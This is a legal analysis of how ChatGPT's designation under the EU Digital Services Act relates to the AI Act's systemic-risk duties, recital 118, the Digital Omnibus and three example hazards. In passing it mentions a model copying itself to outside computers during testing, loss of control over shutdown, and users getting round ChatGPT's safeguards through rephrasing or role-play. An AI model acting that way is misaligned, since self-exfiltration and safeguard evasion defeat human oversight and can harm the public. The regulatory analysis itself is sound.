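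It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission had not yet published the decision when it updated its register of designated services on 6 November 2026. The register lists the service as "ChatGPT", with OpenAI Ireland Limited as its provider and 159.1 million monthly users. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this figure counts only people who use the search function, and that many conversations involve no search.

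Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it more narrowly, as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not its conversational part. OpenAI's statement, in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, also refers only to "ChatGPT search".

The name in the register doesn't settle which functions are covered. WhatsApp is also listed, but the Commission designated it because of its Channels feature, not because of private messages. The Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a report on the DSA's user threshold, can support either side. In it, the Commission calls for designations with a "sufficiently broad" scope but accepts that some functions fall outside the DSA's categories because they "do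 not intermediate content from third parties". An answer that the model writes only from its training could be one of those functions. Lorente and Gardhouse would reply that a trained model stores knowledge much as a search engine's index does. That argument is hard to reconcile with the DSA's definition of a search engine, which requires searches of websites.

OpenAI may have to assess risks from the chat function even if the Commission did not designate it. Article 34(1) of the DSA covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function is one. The model determines when to search the web and writes up the results, so OpenAI could hardly assess the search function without looking at the model. A long conversation in which ChatGPT never searches is further from what the Commission designated. On any reading, the Commission designated a service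 and not a model, so the designation does not cover the use of the same model by a hospital or a software firm that OpenAI supplies.

### Recital 118 step by step

Recital 118 of the AI Act explains how the two laws fit together when a model works inside a designated service. The full text, in Holistic AI's *Recital 118*, can be broken into four steps:

1. A company builds an AI system or model into a very large platform or search engine.
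2. To that extent, the system or model comes under the DSA's rules on assessing and reducing risk.
3. The "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled".
4. The presumption does not hold if "significant systemic risks" outside the DSA "emerge and are identified" in the model.

The sensible reading of the presumption is that a company must carry out its DSA duties to benefit from it. Read literally, the presumption follows as soon as the DSA's rules apply, which can't be right because a company that ignored those rules would also benefit under the AI Act. OpenAI's duties as a very large search engine do not apply until January 2027, so in early December 2026 it could not yet rely on the presumption, although the Commission could already enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

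The word "corresponding" also limits the presumption. Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks has a clear counterpart in the DSA, but its duties to protect the model against theft and to test it with state-of-the-art methods do not. The DSA requires an independent audit, but an auditor who checks how OpenAI assessed its search service may not have tested what the model can do in a laboratory or on a computer network.

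It is also unclear whose obligations the recital refers to. The question hardly arises for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's group of companies both runs the service and develops its models. But if a search company licensed a model from another developer, the search company would do the DSA assessment and the developer would have the AI Act duties. It would be odd to presume that the developer had met those duties because the search company had done its assessment properly.

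The exception in the fourth step is difficult to apply because somebody has to examine the model to find any risks that the DSA does not cover. That examination is one of the duties that the presumption might seem to make unnecessary. If OpenAI relied on the presumption and stopped examining its models, the risks that would defeat the presumption might go unnoticed. The exception therefore works only if OpenAI keeps evaluating its models or the Commission evaluates them.

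The presumption also has limited legal weight because it appears only in a recital. In *Nilsson* (1998) the Court of Justice held that a law's preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from its articles. Article 55 has no exception for models in designated services. OpenAI could therefore use recital 118 to argue against doing the same assessment twice, but not to avoid a duty altogether.

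### Overlap without identity

The presumption makes sense only if the two concepts of systemic risk overlap. Otherwise, assessing a search engine for risks to health and fundamental rights would give the Commission no information about the model inside it, and there would be no reason to give OpenAI credit for that assessment. The exception assumes that the concepts also differ, since it applies to systemic risks from a model that the DSA does not cover.

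The DSA's list of systemic risks is probably open, but those risks must come from the service, its related systems or the way people use it. If a model copies itself to outside computers while OpenAI is testing it, before it becomes part of ChatGPT, the danger may be serious, but it does not come from a search engine. The same is true if thieves steal the model and run it on their own machines.

The recital therefore shows that the DSA does not cover everything the AI Act does. The reverse is also true, but it follows from the words "specific to" in Article 3(65), not from the recital.

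The recital is only modest evidence of what "systemic risk" means in Article 3(65). It uses the same term for both laws, which suggests that the lawmakers thought the laws dealt with related problems. But it connects companies' duties under the two laws rather than the definitions. A legislature can accept one assessment in place of another without giving their terms the same meaning, just as many countries accept foreign driving licences although their own driving tests are different.

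### Supervision after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act, which divides supervision of AI systems between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office already had powers over a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Those powers are now exclusive, with some exceptions, and apply even when the system and model come from different companies in the same group. The AI Office also has exclusive powers over AI systems that "constitute" a very large platform or search engine or are integrated into one, even if the model comes from an unrelated developer.

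ChatGPT falls under both rules. The table shows who supervises what, using a recruitment firm as an example of a business customer.

| Activity | Law | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a search engine | DSA | The Commission, in cooperation with the Irish media regulator |
| OpenAI provides ChatGPT as an AI system | AI Act | The AI Office, exclusively |
| OpenAI provides the general-purpose model | AI Act | The Commission, exclusively, as before |
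| A recruitment firm uses ChatGPT to compare job applicants | AI Act | National authorities |

Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the risk assessment, mitigation and audit that the DSA requires are the "first point of entry" for an AI system in a designated service. The officials who enforce the DSA may ask for the AI Office's opinion on any parallel assessment under the AI Act. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

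This is more cautious than recital 118. The Omnibus describes the DSA assessment as a first point of entry, but does not state that an AI system which passes it has met the AI Act's requirements. Recital 32 also concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55's systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models. The lawmakers did not use the Omnibus to turn the presumption in recital 118 into an article.

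Although the Commission is in charge of both laws, under recital 32 its officials may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI gave the Commission internal figures about teenagers' use of ChatGPT in a DSA investigation, the AI Office could use them in a case about the model only with OpenAI's consent. Otherwise, it would have to request them under the AI Act or rely on the risk assessment reports that the DSA requires designated services to publish. The recital also requires the authorities to take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

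### Three hazards under both laws

The Code of Practice specifies four risks that providers who follow it must always assess for a model with systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result worse.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
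- Cyber offence covers help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers, through persuasion or deception.

Recital 41 of the Omnibus says the AI Act's codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that following one creates no presumption of conformity. The list of four is still a good guide to what providers will examine most closely.

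The three hazards in the table all involve ChatGPT. In the first, it tells people before a national election that polling stations close at 10 p.m., when they really close at 8 p.m. In the second, it helps a malicious user overcome technical obstacles to making a biological weapon. In the third, a 14-year-old talks to it for hours every night, becomes dependent on it and withdraws from friends.

| Hazard | DSA category | Is Article 3(65) met? | One of the Code's four specified risks? |
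|---|---|---|---|
| False voting information | Electoral processes, Article 34(1)(c) | Probably not, if it is an ordinary error that weaker models also make | No, unless somebody uses the model for a campaign of deception; then harmful manipulation |
| Help with a biological weapon | Public security, Article 34(1)(c), and public health, Article 34(1)(d) | Probably yes, if the model helps significantly more than weaker ones | Yes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
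| Harm to a minor's mental health | Minors and mental well-being, Article 34(1)(d) | Doubtful; it would need large-scale harm that is significantly worse with the most advanced models | Usually no |

#### False voting information

The DSA clearly covers the wrong closing time. ChatGPT would probably search the web to answer the question, so the hazard falls within even the narrow reading of the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources to matter most for risks such as those to elections. If the wrong time came from an outdated web page, OpenAI could fix it by giving priority to the electoral authority's site, without changing the model.

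The DSA's mention of elections and ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are not enough to make the error systemic under the AI Act. Suppose that 3 million voters ask when polls close. An advanced model that gives the wrong answer to one in 100 of them misleads 30,000 people, while an older model that gives it to five in 100 misleads 150,000. The risk falls as the model improves, so it is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities.

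The answer could change if a political group used the model to hold thousands of tailored conversations, each meant to persuade a particular voter to stay at home. An advanced model might do this far better than a weaker one, and the harm would affect voting rights and perhaps society as a whole. The Commission would still have to show a significant impact on the Union market. The DSA would help to judge how serious the effect was, because one criterion in recital 79 is whether people can restore the earlier situation, and a correction published after polling day would come too late to do that.

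#### Help with a biological weapon

The biological weapon fits the AI Act's definition much better. An epidemic would harm public health and disrupt trade, and if OpenAI supplies the model to other companies, the dangerous ability can end up in their products too. The DSA also covers the hazard, at least when it arises through the designated service. Lorente and Gardhouse place instructions for building weapons under the DSA's category of illegal content. The categories of public security and public health fit better, because the illegal-content category concerns dissemination and ChatGPT writes each answer for a single user.

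OpenAI might therefore argue that the DSA covers the biological risk, so the exception in recital 118 does not apply and the presumption protects it. This argument is weak because the DSA covers the risk only within ChatGPT, where OpenAI can filter requests and suspend accounts. A business customer using the model may have weaker safeguards, and someone who stole it would have none. A good DSA assessment could show that ChatGPT is fairly safe but provide little information about the model's risks outside ChatGPT. The exception should therefore depend on whether the DSA assessment examined the danger from the model itself, not on whether the DSA lists "public security" as a risk.

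Treating ChatGPT as a search engine could also mislead an assessor about what the model adds. An assessor of a search engine would naturally ask whether the user could have found the same page elsewhere. But a model may be dangerous even if every fact it uses is public, because it can explain why an experiment failed and suggest what to try next. Under Article 3(65), the assessor has to compare the model with less capable models, not just with the web.

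The DSA is more useful as a source of evidence. According to Recital 118, very large services must assess potential misuse, and Lorente and Gardhouse describe how users get round ChatGPT's safeguards by rephrasing requests or asking it to play a role. A published DSA report describing such attempts would, like Amazon's advertising rules, be evidence that the misuse was foreseeable.

#### Harm to a minor's mental health

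The DSA's risk categories include minors and mental well-being, and the Commission has already applied them to compulsive use of TikTok. The scope of the designation matters most for this hazard, because the 14-year-old's conversations may involve no web search. If the chat function is not a related system, the DSA's duties on systemic risk might not cover the harmful conversations. OpenAI's classification also matters because Article 28 of the DSA, which requires special protection for minors, applies to online platforms and not to search engines.

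One child's distress, however serious, would not be a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Commission would need evidence that the harm was widespread enough to threaten public health or another listed interest and to have a significant impact on the Union market. It would also have to show that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, even though people can become attached to much simpler chatbots. It might be able to do so if studies showed that an advanced model's skill at remembering and persuading made dependence significantly more common or severe.

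Harmful manipulation is the closest match among the Code's specified risks, but a chatbot that a lonely teenager finds hard to leave is not necessarily distorting the behaviour of a large group. OpenAI would have to consider this hazard under the Code's general process for identifying other risks. The Commission's TikTok case suggests what to measure, such as how long minors use the service at night. Those figures could show how common the problem is, but only a comparison with weaker models could show whether it is a systemic risk under Article 3(65).
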